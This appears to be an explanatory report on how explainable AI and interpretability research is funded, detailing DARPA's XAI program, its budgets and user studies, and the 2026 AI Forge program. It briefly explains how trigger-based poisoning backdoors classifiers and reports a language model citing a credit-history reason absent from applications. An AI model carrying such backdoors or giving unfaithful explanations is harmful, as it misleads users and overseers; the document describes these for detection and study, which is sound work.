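# Public and Private Funding of Explainable AI Research

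## What counts as explainable AI research, and who pays for it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making an AI system's decisions understandable to the people who use or oversee it. A bank officer may want to know why a credit model turned down an applicant. An engineer may want to know which part of a chatbot produces its mistakes. Much of this work is now called interpretability, which means studying a model's internals or behavior to learn why it behaves as it does. Governments pay for some XAI research through defense agencies, science agencies and safety institutes, and AI companies, investors and foundations pay for the rest.

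### Why a neural network is a black box

Early AI systems ran mostly on rules and logic and could print a trace of their inference steps. Gunning and Aha (2019) write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that users often found these traces unhelpful.

A neural network leaves no such trace. It is a long chain of arithmetic. During training, a computer adjusts the numbers in that chain, called weights or parameters, a little at a time until the outputs fit the data. Engineers design the training process. In almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits.

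The term "black box" is slightly odd, because a researcher who has the weights can see everything inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that such a researcher can compute the output for any input, repeat any experiment exactly and change any number inside the network. The hard part is turning the numbers into a statement such as "this model treats a short job history as a risk". Google's Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized model, has 12 billion parameters, and a useful explanation of one decision has to summarize the joint effect of a great many of them.

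### Explaining to a user, or looking inside

DARPA, which funds high-risk research for the US military, planned its 2017–2021 XAI program with the user in mind. It wanted systems that could explain their rationale to a person, show their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to pursue a recommendation from a data-analysis system. Whether an explanation works therefore depends partly on human psychology, which is one reason DARPA preferred the term "explainable" to "interpretable".

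Research on a model's internals usually serves a developer or auditor who wants to predict, monitor or repair the model. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the internal parts of a neural network that cause a given behavior. Sharkey and colleagues associate it with the question of how a model solves a general class of problems, and they trace a separate line of work to the question of why a model made a particular decision. They also describe an older but still active approach of building models simple enough to read directly, such as small decision trees.

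Suppose a loan model refuses an applicant who has high debts and a short job history. An explanation for the applicant would rank the inputs by how much each affected the decision. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (2025), a review of language models in lending, found that LIME and SHAP are the most common tools for explaining a trained model's outputs. LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the application and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in the model's output.

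SHAP divides the result among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Suppose the model gives a typical applicant a 60% chance of approval and this applicant 20%. With only this applicant's debt figure filled in, the chance is 35%; with only the job history, it is 50%. The debt figure lowers the chance by 25 points if it is added first (60 to 35) and 30 if it is added second (50 to 20), an average of 27.5. The job history lowers it by 10 or 15 points, an average of 12.5. The two averages add up to the full drop of 40 points and show the applicant that debt mattered about twice as much as job history.

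None of that required looking inside the model. A mechanistic study of the same refusal would look for an internal component, perhaps a pattern of activity that rises with debt, switch it off, and run the application again. If the refusal turns into an approval, the component helped cause the refusal. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, treats controlled interventions as the gold standard for finding which parts of a model cause a behavior. In one variant, researchers scramble the words "Space Needle" in a prompt so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restore its internal states to find out which ones bring the answer back.

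Real networks rarely give such a clear result. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-2, an early language model, had to supply the right name in a sentence. Switching off one name-related feature weakened the model's preference for that name and had essentially no effect on other prompts. With fifteen such features switched off, 98% of the answers were still correct. A refusal that persists after a component is switched off therefore doesn't rule out that component as a cause, since other parts of the network may carry the same information.

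Mortgage decisions also provide a case where a model's internals revealed a difference that its outputs did not. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of synthetic applications that were identical except that one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. The approval rates were nearly equal, at 27.13% and 27.27%. Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until just before the end. The researchers added multiples of that difference to the model's middle layers while it processed 32 applications with White-associated names that it had approved. At the highest strength, nearly all of the approvals became refusals. Applying the opposite change to applications with Black-associated names had little effect.

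A ranking of inputs would have missed this, because the name made no measurable difference to the outcomes. However, the highest strength was forty times the average gap between paired applications, so the experiment shows that the signal can change decisions, but not whether it ever does so in ordinary use. The researchers also tried to trace the signal to particular features with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into more readable pieces, but found no feature that corresponded to race.

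### Convincing explanations that are wrong

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the more plausible highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning.

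The thought experiment bears on how a funder should judge results. DARPA planned to measure users' satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. High scores on most of these would show that the explanations helped people, which is worth paying for, but not that they were true. One of DARPA's measures, whether users can predict what the system will do, comes closer to showing that an explanation is true.

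Language models make the problem worse because they write their own explanations and write them fluently. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models two versions of real mortgage applications, one with data for a minority neighborhood and one with data for a mostly White neighborhood. The applications contained no credit history, but one model, adapted for finance, still gave credit history as a reason for refusal. Among the Georgia applications from mostly Black neighborhoods that it refused in both versions, it gave this reason 52.6% of the time with the original neighborhood and 45.9% with the White one. An applicant who received this reason would have no cause to doubt it, though larger models with fuller applications might do better.

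Regulation B, a US rule on lending, requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, said that lenders must do so even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately. Regulation B is still in force, but the CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to the National Consumer Law Center's entry on it.

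Researchers still disagree about how often models' own explanations mislead. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found the explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a test in which an observer sees a model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and tries to predict the answer to a slightly altered question. Seeing the explanations improved the predictions. These findings are compatible because an explanation can carry real information about a model and still misstate the reasons for a particular decision. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

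The difficulty remains when researchers look inside the model. Some newer tools translate internal activity into sentences, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" may read well but be unfaithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would ask that an explanation match the model's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different things.

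### The forms that money takes

Funding reaches this research in six main forms, which differ in what the payer gets and in how much an outsider can find out.

| Form | What the payer gets | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Government contract | Agreed work on a schedule, often with formal tests | The award, less often its breakdown |
| Grant | Research that the recipient proposed | Recipient, title and amount |
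| Company payroll | Research that the company directs and may keep private | Publications, rarely the cost |
| Equity investment | A share in a company and the hope of a return | The size of the round, not the part spent on research |
| Gift | Support for a cause, with few or no conditions | Whatever donor or recipient publishes |
| Compute credits | Research on processors that the payer provides or rents | A face value, if anything |

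Governments have a standard economic reason to fund this research. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists interpretability among the kinds of research that support long-term growth but offer any one company little short-term return, so firms invest less than society would want. AI companies do employ interpretability teams, so the argument is about how much they spend and on which questions.

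The funder pays for research and the performer does it, and the two are often in different sectors. Charles River Analytics, a company, used public money to run one of the teams in DARPA's XAI program, with researchers from two universities. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England, which supported their study, but a compute grant came from the charity BlueDot Impact. Some programs mix public and private money. The UK AI Security Institute announced 60 grants from its Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for research on keeping AI systems to human intentions. The fund's backers include government bodies, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), nobody has published how much each backer contributed.

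Public budget figures also come at different stages. A US agency requests money, Congress enacts an amount, and the agency then records what it spent or committed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* describes a process in which a national research plan lists interpretability as a priority, agencies include it in their requests, and Congress decides. Private pledges, like agency requests, can differ from the amount spent. The FTX Future Fund announced about $160 million at its launch in 2022 and had paid out $18.7 million in named AI safety grants when it collapsed that November, by the count in *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong.

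### Why nobody has a total

No official total exists for funding of explainable AI or interpretability, mainly because budgets include the work under broader headings. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US civilian funder of university computer science, is typical. In its fiscal year 2026 request, NSF divides AI funding by directorate, with no line for interpretability, and notes that the amounts may overlap with other topics. The AI total also needs careful reading, because it rises 3%, from $635.65 million in the 2024 plan to $655.23 million in the 2026 request, while the computer science directorate's share falls by 17%.

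Inconsistent terminology is also an obstacle. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes two research communities, one that began with vision models and one in language processing. They pursued similar goals, at first with little contact, and their vocabularies only partly overlap. A search of grant titles for "mechanistic interpretability" would therefore miss much of the relevant work.

Private spending is even harder to track because companies rarely itemize it. Our World in Data's *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) excludes companies' internal research spending, government funding and all publicly traded firms, so it omits Google's research budget. Manifund's table of philanthropic funders covers all of AI safety, relies on best guesses, and may double-count money that one funder passes to another.

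The nearest thing to a total from 2025 or 2026 is in *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which counts $1.04 million in grants for interpretability out of $763.6 million for AI safety as a whole. The figure comes from a hand-built table of events up to June 2026, which assigns each itemized grant to a single research direction. Large general grants are therefore listed under "field-building" or under no direction, even if the recipients spend part of them on interpretability. The essay lists equity separately, including $50 million for Goodfire, an interpretability company. It lists $10 million for DARPA, the amount it gives for a program on robustness, so the XAI program adds nothing to the count. The essay also counts 657 preprints on mechanistic interpretability and closely related methods in 2025 alone, far more than a million dollars could have paid for. The funding tally excludes company payrolls.

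## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017–2021

DARPA began planning its XAI program in 2015 and called for proposals in August 2016. Twelve research teams started work in May 2017, and the program ended in 2021. DARPA budgeted about $73 million for it. The teams developed ways for AI systems to explain their outputs and tested the explanations in user studies with about 12,700 participants.

### What the military wanted

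DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One was the intelligence analyst who must judge a data-analysis system's recommendations. Gunning and Aha note that such systems often raise false alarms and can become less reliable when the data changes. The other was an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle, such as a drone, on missions and needs to know which tasks it will handle badly.

DARPA also expected people to hold back from using AI fully until they trusted it not to fail, according to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016). Its goal was what it called appropriate trust: users should learn when to rely on a system and when to ignore it, rather than simply become more comfortable with it. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed questions that a user might ask such a system, including "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct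 an error?"

DARPA told bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) to assume that the user would be an expert in the task but not in machine learning. Systems had to convey their uncertainty but did not have to adapt their explanations to each user's level of expertise.

DARPA chose two test areas, which it called challenge problems. According to the program's web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, each combined an important type of machine learning with an important military activity. In data analytics, a system picks out items of interest in images, video or text, and an analyst reviews its choices. In autonomy, a system learns by trial and error to carry out simulated missions, and an operator reviews what it did before deciding which future tasks to give it.

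### Three strategies and twelve teams

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on August 10, 2016. The next day David Gunning, the program's first manager, briefed potential bidders. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) listed two technical areas for them. The first covered explainable learning systems, each with a model and an interface to present its explanations. The second covered the psychology of explanation. A third area, evaluation, went to the Naval Research Laboratory so that developers would not be the only judges of their own systems. Bidders had about three weeks to submit abstracts and until November 1 to submit full proposals, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA artificial intelligence project aims to help humans and machines get along* (2016).

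At the time, the most accurate models were often the hardest to explain. A person could follow a decision tree, but a neural network usually made better predictions. DARPA saw three ways to improve explanations without losing much accuracy:

- **Deep explanation** changes a neural network so that it learns features a person can recognize, or trains it to produce an explanation along with its answer.
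- **Interpretable models** replace the network with a model whose structure a person can follow.
- **Model induction** leaves the original model alone and builds a simpler approximation from its inputs and outputs, as LIME does.

DARPA wanted a range of methods that later developers could choose from, and the eleven development teams had very different ideas. Universities led seven of the teams.

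| Lead organization | What the team set out to build | Test area |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Neural networks that explain themselves, partly by modeling what the user believes | Both |
| Charles River Analytics | Causal accounts of a trained model, presented as narratives | Both |
| UCLA | Structured descriptions of scenes and tasks, explained through dialogue | Both |
| Oregon State University | Game-playing agents whose decisions users can inspect one at a time | Autonomy |
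| PARC | A simulated drone that shares a set of terms with its operator | Autonomy |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Explanations of systems that learn by trial and error | Autonomy |
| SRI International | Answers about images and video, shown with the visual evidence | Data analytics |
| Raytheon BBN | Neural networks with parts matched to everyday concepts | Data analytics |
| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models that users can correct | Data analytics |
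| Texas A&M University | Simple models that mimic complex ones | Data analytics |
| Rutgers University | Training examples selected to teach users how a model decides | Data analytics |

Some of this work was close to what researchers now call mechanistic interpretability. Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When the neurons for both were active, the system could output the explanation that an object was a bicycle because it had wheels and handlebars. Charles River Analytics searched a trained network for user-defined concepts, such as features of a pedestrian. It then included or removed each concept, observed the effect on the network's output, and built a causal model from the results.

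The twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation. It reviewed the literature on how people explain things to one another, collected real cases of people explaining complex systems, and advised the other teams on how to measure whether an explanation had worked.

### What the program cost

DARPA listed the XAI program separately in its budget documents to Congress, so the program's cost is easier to trace than that of most interpretability research. The figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2020 come from DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). A US fiscal year starts in October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends.

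| Fiscal year | XAI program | Stage of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.090 million | Unconfirmed |
| 2018 | $17.446 million | Actual |
| 2019 | $18.830 million | Enacted |
| 2020 | $26.050 million | Requested |
| Total | $73.416 million | Mixed |

The last three years in the table total $62.3 million. The 2017 figure is less certain than the others, but it is plausible for a year in which the teams worked for only about five months. The final cost may have differed from the total because DARPA may have received or spent a different amount than it requested for 2020, and because the program was scheduled to run until May 2021, about eight months into a fiscal year that the table omits.

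DARPA's 2020 request for XAI was 38% above the 2019 amount. The agency attributed the increase to continued development, faster integration of the methods into working systems, and more testing. It was also expanding its AI research more broadly. In February 2018, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) projected $90.8 million in 2020 for the budget project that contained XAI. In March 2019, DARPA requested $161.2 million for that project. XAI was the largest of the project's eight programs, but its share of the project's budget had fallen from 25% in 2018 to 16% in the 2020 request.

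Two teams disclosed the size of their awards. Charles River Analytics put its contract at close to $8 million, which also supported researchers at the University of Massachusetts and Brown University. Oregon State received $6.5 million. Together the awards equal about a fifth of the program's budget. Dividing the $73.4 million equally among all twelve teams would have given each about $6.1 million and left nothing for the Naval Research Laboratory. So these two awards were probably larger than average, or part of the money came from the 2021 budget.

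### How DARPA tested the explanations

The program had two phases. In the first, which lasted 18 months, each team tested its system on a problem of its own choice. The Naval Research Laboratory gave the teams a template with four conditions:

1. People use the new system without explanations.
2. They use it with a full explanation of every decision or action.
3. They use it with partial explanations.
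4. They use a standard system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing the first two conditions shows what the explanations add. The fourth shows whether the new system performs the task worse than an ordinary one. This matters because a good recommendation without an explanation may be more useful than a poor one that is clearly explained.

For the second phase, planned to last 30 months, DARPA intended to test the teams on common problems set by the government. It also wanted IHMC's team to build a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work. The budget request for 2020 included both plans. The evaluators dropped the common problems because they decided they would learn more from a variety. IHMC's team found a computational model too difficult and produced descriptive models instead, which helped the other teams design their experiments.

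Once the program dropped the common problems, DARPA had no direct way to tell which of its eleven approaches worked best. If one team explains bird photographs and another explains moves in a strategy game, a difference in their scores may reflect the task as much as the method. In the final year, the evaluation team, led by Eric Vorm of the Naval Research Laboratory, introduced a system for scoring the user studies on their choice of task and participants, their hypothesis, and their analysis. The scores measured how well a study was designed, not how good its explanations were.

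### What the evaluations found

Matt Turek, who took over as program manager in 2019, summarized the results in slides from July 2021. According to Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a researcher guided about 1,900 of the participants through the experiment, while the other 10,800 worked through it on their own, for example on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. DARPA had told bidders that it would select people with average expertise in the problem domain for the second phase. Self-guided online participants make large samples affordable, but they may respond to an explanation quite differently from an analyst whose job depends on the answer.

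People preferred systems that explained their decisions. This is the least informative of the findings, since a plausible explanation may not reflect how the system made its decision. Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse.

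These findings are a reason for military buyers not to attach an explanation to every output. An analyst sorting hundreds of easy, mostly correct alerts would gain little from reading an explanation of each one, but might gain a lot from explanations of the doubtful ones, if the system could identify them. Turek also notes that measures can change over time, so one short session may not reliably predict how people will use a system after months of experience.

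A project by Rutgers and GE Healthcare tested explanations on radiologists. Its system looked for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that is a common battlefield injury, and explained each decision by showing similar training images. The radiologists could predict the system's answer more effectively than they could identify the condition itself. This suggests they had learned something about the system beyond what they already knew about lungs, though Turek does not say in his summary how well they would have done without the examples.

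Carnegie Mellon's team built a tool to help people detect "poisoned" image classifiers. An attacker poisons a classifier by tampering with its training so that it misclassifies images containing a hidden trigger, such as a colored patch. The tool generated altered images that suggested possible triggers, which a person then tested. As of September 2020, a person using the tool outperformed existing automated detectors. The team also found that the attack worked without the exact trigger, so someone other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

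The Berkeley-led team produced evidence against DARPA's assumption that accuracy trades off against explainability. Its method, Guided Zoom, checks whether the part of an image behind a classifier's decision resembles the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and can correct the answer if it does not. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird images, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains are modest, but they show that a technique developed for explanation can also catch errors. They were achieved without anyone reading an explanation, so they do not show whether users would understand the system any better.

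In another Berkeley experiment, people gave a self-driving system advice as written rules. The advice improved safety in the tests and increased users' trust more than explanations did. The safety improvement is the more important result, because greater trust is only good if the system is trustworthy.

Testing on this scale was unusual. In 2025 Ashley Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded defense research center, published a survey titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability they identified, they found that 128, or 0.7%, reported some form of human study. They used search terms to find likely user studies, so they probably missed some. Even if they missed nine out of ten, the share would be 7%.

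User studies are slower and more expensive than computer tests, and each one in the XAI program needed approval from a local ethics board and then from a Defense Department office. DARPA's teams ran them because the program required it, which suggests that funders could correct much of the neglect of user studies through the terms of their awards. Funders would also have to pay for a mix of expertise, since the program's managers concluded that the most effective teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in how people use computers.

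### Oregon State's search for an explanation that works

Oregon State's team wanted to help users decide when an AI should act on their behalf. It studied this with strategy games, which let the researchers control the situation and recruit people who understood the task. *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of studies in which each disappointing or incomplete result led to the next experiment.

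The first study had 124 participants and a simple game that the researchers built themselves. An AI agent controlled a tank in the middle of a map with four quadrants and had to choose which quadrant to attack. The researchers compared four versions of the display:

- no explanation
- a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the scene that the agent is paying attention to
- reward bars, which split the agent's forecast for each action into types of gain and loss
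- both the map and the bars

Suppose the agent predicts that attacking one quadrant will earn 60 points for damage to the enemy and lose 20 for damage to itself, while attacking another will earn 50 and lose 30. A bar chart of these predictions would show that the first option is better on both counts. A saliency map might show that the enemy in the first quadrant influenced the agent's choice, but not whether the agent treated it as a target or a threat.

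Each participant went through 14 of the agent's decisions in a session of about two hours. For each one, they predicted what the agent would do, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group with none.

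The predictions were less encouraging. Reward bars helped more than saliency maps, but every group did well on some decisions and badly on others, and no group showed evidence of improving with practice. Judged by the written descriptions alone, the combined display would have been a success. Being able to describe an agent in general terms evidently did not make people reliable at predicting its next move, a skill closer to what an operator needs.

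The researchers suspected that the agent was part of the problem. It had learned which actions tended to work but had no explicit model of the game, so perhaps there was no coherent reasoning for people to learn. They built a second game inside the commercial strategy game StarCraft 2, along with an agent that planned ahead. Every 30 seconds, the agent ranked its possible purchases of military units, predicted the state of the game after the more promising ones, and repeated the process from each predicted state to build a tree of possible futures. It then chose an action based on the estimated value of the states at the ends of the branches.

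The full tree was a complete and accurate record of how the agent had reached its decision, but it was far too large to read, so the team tried several interface designs to let people explore parts of it.

In the second study, 22 students with experience of strategy games but no expertise in AI assessed an agent. Half saw the planning agent's tree. The other half used the same interface with an agent that did not plan, so their display stopped after one step. The researchers counted the comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on an explanation:

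| Type of comment | Agent without planning | Agent with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Observation taken directly from the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Inference about how the agent reasons | 9 | 16 |
| Report of a flaw, or of a confusing explanation | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the eleven people who saw the tree made at least one such comment, compared with five of the eleven who did not see it. The team called this encouraging, which seems about right for so small a study. The tree gave people more to comment on, so some increase was likely even if they understood the agent no better. The last category also combines comments that identify a real flaw, which show some understanding, with comments that the explanation is confusing, which may not.

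The Oregon State team saw that participants were trying to understand the agent while also working out a method for doing so. The US Army had faced a similar problem in training and in the mid-1970s devised the After-Action Review, a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. The team adapted it for AI. A facilitator explains the setting and the agent's objective. For each decision under review, participants consider what should happen, describe what happened, explain it, and record what they have learned. They finish with an overall assessment of the agent.

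An early trial with 11 participants used index cards and printed pictures instead of working software. The researchers stopped the game at every third decision to ask participants what they thought should happen over the next three rounds, and after those rounds asked what had happened and why. The prompts affected how participants thought about the agent. They mostly discussed possible outcomes when asked what should happen next, and how to get the agent to behave differently when asked what they would change.

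The last experiment gave two groups of experienced players the same explanations, but only one group also followed the review procedure. Both groups had to find genuine flaws in the agent's reasoning, not ones planted by the researchers. The group that followed the procedure had significantly better precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that a person reports). Participants can raise precision by reporting only obvious flaws, or recall by reporting everything, so an improvement in both is good evidence that they were judging the agent better.

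Both groups had the same explanations, so the improvement came from the review procedure. The experiment cannot show whether the explanations alone helped, because no group went without them. The review also takes time, so it would suit an operator who is deciding, between missions, which tasks to hand over to an autonomous system, as DARPA's plans for autonomy envisaged, but not someone with seconds to accept or reject a recommendation.

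### What lasted

DARPA had promised to finish with a library of software modules that others could develop for military or commercial use. The result was XAITK, a public website that collects the program's code, papers and reports, which might otherwise have stayed with a dozen teams. But the teams had written their software for particular games, datasets and classifiers, so anyone with a different system would still have to adapt it.

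There is little evidence on military use of the program's work. In May 2022 the Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) included the program in a set of project summaries. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022) still describes what the program aims to create in the present tense, a year after the scheduled end, and mentions no system in service. The work on poisoned classifiers probably came closest to a practical security application, because Carnegie Mellon's team collaborated on it with TrojAI, a program on the same threat run by the US intelligence community's research agency.

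DARPA evidently did not rely on explanation alone to make AI trustworthy. In fiscal 2018, while the XAI program was still in its first phase, the agency also spent $15.7 million on a program called Assured Autonomy. This program tried to guarantee that a learning system would stay within safety limits, using mathematical verification, simulation and monitors that detect when conditions no longer resemble the training data. An operator could benefit from such a guarantee without understanding the system's reasons. Over fiscal 2018 to 2020, DARPA spent, received or requested $58.8 million for Assured Autonomy, nearly as much as the $62.3 million for XAI.

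Some parts of the XAI program apply to current models better than others. The teams worked mainly with image classifiers, systems that answered questions about pictures, and agents that played games or drove simulated vehicles. Some of their methods transfer poorly to language models. For example, Oregon State's planning agent used a search tree that recorded the options it had considered and the value it gave them, but a language model produces no such record. It can write out its reasoning, but the text may not reflect how it reached its answer, as in the mortgage experiments by Agarwal and colleagues.

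Model induction has remained more useful because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs. LIME is still widely used, but it predates DARPA's call for proposals, so it can't be credited to the program. Researchers also still try to match parts of a network to concepts, now often with sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. This remains unreliable, as Tripathy and Buckmann's unsuccessful search for a race feature showed.

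The experimental methods are the part of the program's work that depends least on the technology. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot's explanations help loan officers can still compare officers who see them with officers who don't, include cases that the model gets wrong, and ask for a prediction before revealing the model's answer. The Lincoln Laboratory survey suggests that few researchers take even the basic step of involving people.

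## AI Forge: the DARPA and NSF program launched in 2026

Between 2021 and 2025, US defense and intelligence agencies funded research on explanation mostly as part of wider efforts to make AI reliable and secure. DARPA invested more than $2 billion through its AI Next campaign, which began in 2018, and explanation was one of many techniques in its AI programs, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. Its AI Quantified program (AIQ) looked for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, ran TrojAI, which developed ways to detect poisoned models. DARPA also announced SABER, in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness*, to find a team that would probe autonomous ground vehicles and rotary-wing aircraft for weaknesses and assess how those weaknesses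 would affect an operation. Interpretability could help with this work, for instance by exposing a hidden trigger inside a model, but it was not the main goal of any of these three programs.

DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge in June 2026 with interpretability as one of its three research areas. In its first round, the program offered university teams up to $1.5 million for a year's work, plus access to large models and compute.

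### From the AI Action Plan to 129 universities

The program began with a sentence in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. The administration called for DARPA to lead a program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. AI control means techniques for making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working under deliberate attack. The sentence set no budget or deadline.

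Policy groups had asked for something similar. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* collection urged the government to prioritize AI assurance and security research in the plan. Another memo from the federation proposed research agreements between interpretability experts and government agencies. AI Forge also involves AI companies, which own many of the models that most need explaining.

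In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies at a workshop for the program. The participants agreed on the most important problems, according to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the program's first report. DARPA does not name the companies in the report or list universities among the participants, although universities will lead all the research. The chosen problems therefore reflect what the buyers and sellers of AI want solved, which may differ from what researchers think they can solve.

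DARPA published the report on June 1, 2026, with 15 research challenges, five in each area. The same day, it issued a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which gave universities three weeks to describe what they could do. Each university could send one response of up to eight pages, authorized by its vice president for research or someone of similar rank. DARPA asked them to rank the three areas by interest. It also asked whether they had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days of being chosen and, if not, what had delayed them.

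The program received nearly 130 responses. Responding committed a university to nothing and put it on a list of potential recipients, so the responses are mainly evidence that universities want the money and believe they can do the work. DARPA's program page overstates this evidence when it describes the responses as validating an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program.

The company GovSignals runs the program's online platform. In late August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, including all seven universities that had led teams in DARPA's XAI program. Stanford, Princeton and the University of Washington were not on the list.

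### How a university wins an award

AI Forge calls each award a Project Venture. DARPA does not contract with the universities directly. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the applications and signs the subcontracts, while a Governing Council chooses the projects. DARPA leads the program and NSF is co-lead, according to slides by the program's manager, Marge (2026), in *Frontier AI for National Security*. The process has seven steps:

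1. A university joins the AI Forge Forum. It does not need an existing federal contract, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*.
2. Riverside Research posts a call for proposals to forum members.
3. The university submits an abstract of up to five pages on one challenge, with a resource estimate, CVs and a letter of endorsement from its administration.
4. The Governing Council reviews the abstracts and invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day.
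5. A principal investigator or co-investigator presents the project, preferably in person. The university generally pays for the trip.
6. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
7. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

DARPA had tried a similar format for AI in biotechnology. It reported that 42 of the 77 presenters at that event won awards, and that 29 of the winners had never worked with the agency before. Short applications and live pitches can evidently bring in newcomers. But those awards were worth at most $300,000, and DARPA made them the same day. AI Forge's winners still have to negotiate a subcontract after Pitch Day, which explains why DARPA wants to know whether a university can sign one within a month.

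The $1.5 million cap in the first cycle covered everything except compute: salaries, student stipends and tuition, travel, subcontractors and the university's overhead. If a university charged overhead at 50% of direct costs, the research team would have $1 million to spend. In June DARPA had described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, so later cycles may allow larger projects.

Applicants estimate how much compute or how many model credits they need. These costs do not count toward the cap, so teams do not have to give up a postdoctoral researcher to pay for more experiments on a large model. These requests have no fixed limit, but teams have to justify their estimates. The first cycle offered only cloud access and did not support machines that universities run themselves.

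Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle. A university with one strong group in interpretability and another in security has to choose between them before the council sees either proposal. The rule limits how many abstracts need review and gives small universities the same number of chances as large ones. It could also exclude a leading university's second-best proposal, even if it is better than most of those submitted. Researchers can get around the limit to some extent by joining another university's bid, because GovSignals does not limit how many abstracts may list the same co-investigator.

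Only US citizens and permanent residents may be principal investigators or co-investigators. Someone working in the United States on an H-1B visa can still serve as a technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs a separate justification form, and DARPA must finish its approval process before that person takes part in the pitch phase. The principal investigator must devote at least 20% of their time to the project, or about two and a half months of full-time work.

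National laboratories and federally funded research centers cannot take part. This excludes MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose researchers documented the field's lack of user studies, although MIT itself is a member of the forum. Companies can join a university's team if Riverside Research approves.

Teams are expected to release their results under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. DARPA hopes AI companies will adopt the methods, and the license would let them do so without negotiating. Foreign companies and militaries could also use the methods, even though DARPA limits who may lead a project.

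### The five interpretability challenges

DARPA's stated aim is "operational interpretability", meaning methods that help people in particular roles understand a model's reasoning, anticipate its failures and oversee it during a mission. In its first report, DARPA calls for "rigorous, mission-relevant benchmarks" to measure whether the methods work. The interpretability challenges do not require trials with operators, such as the user studies that the XAI program required of every team.

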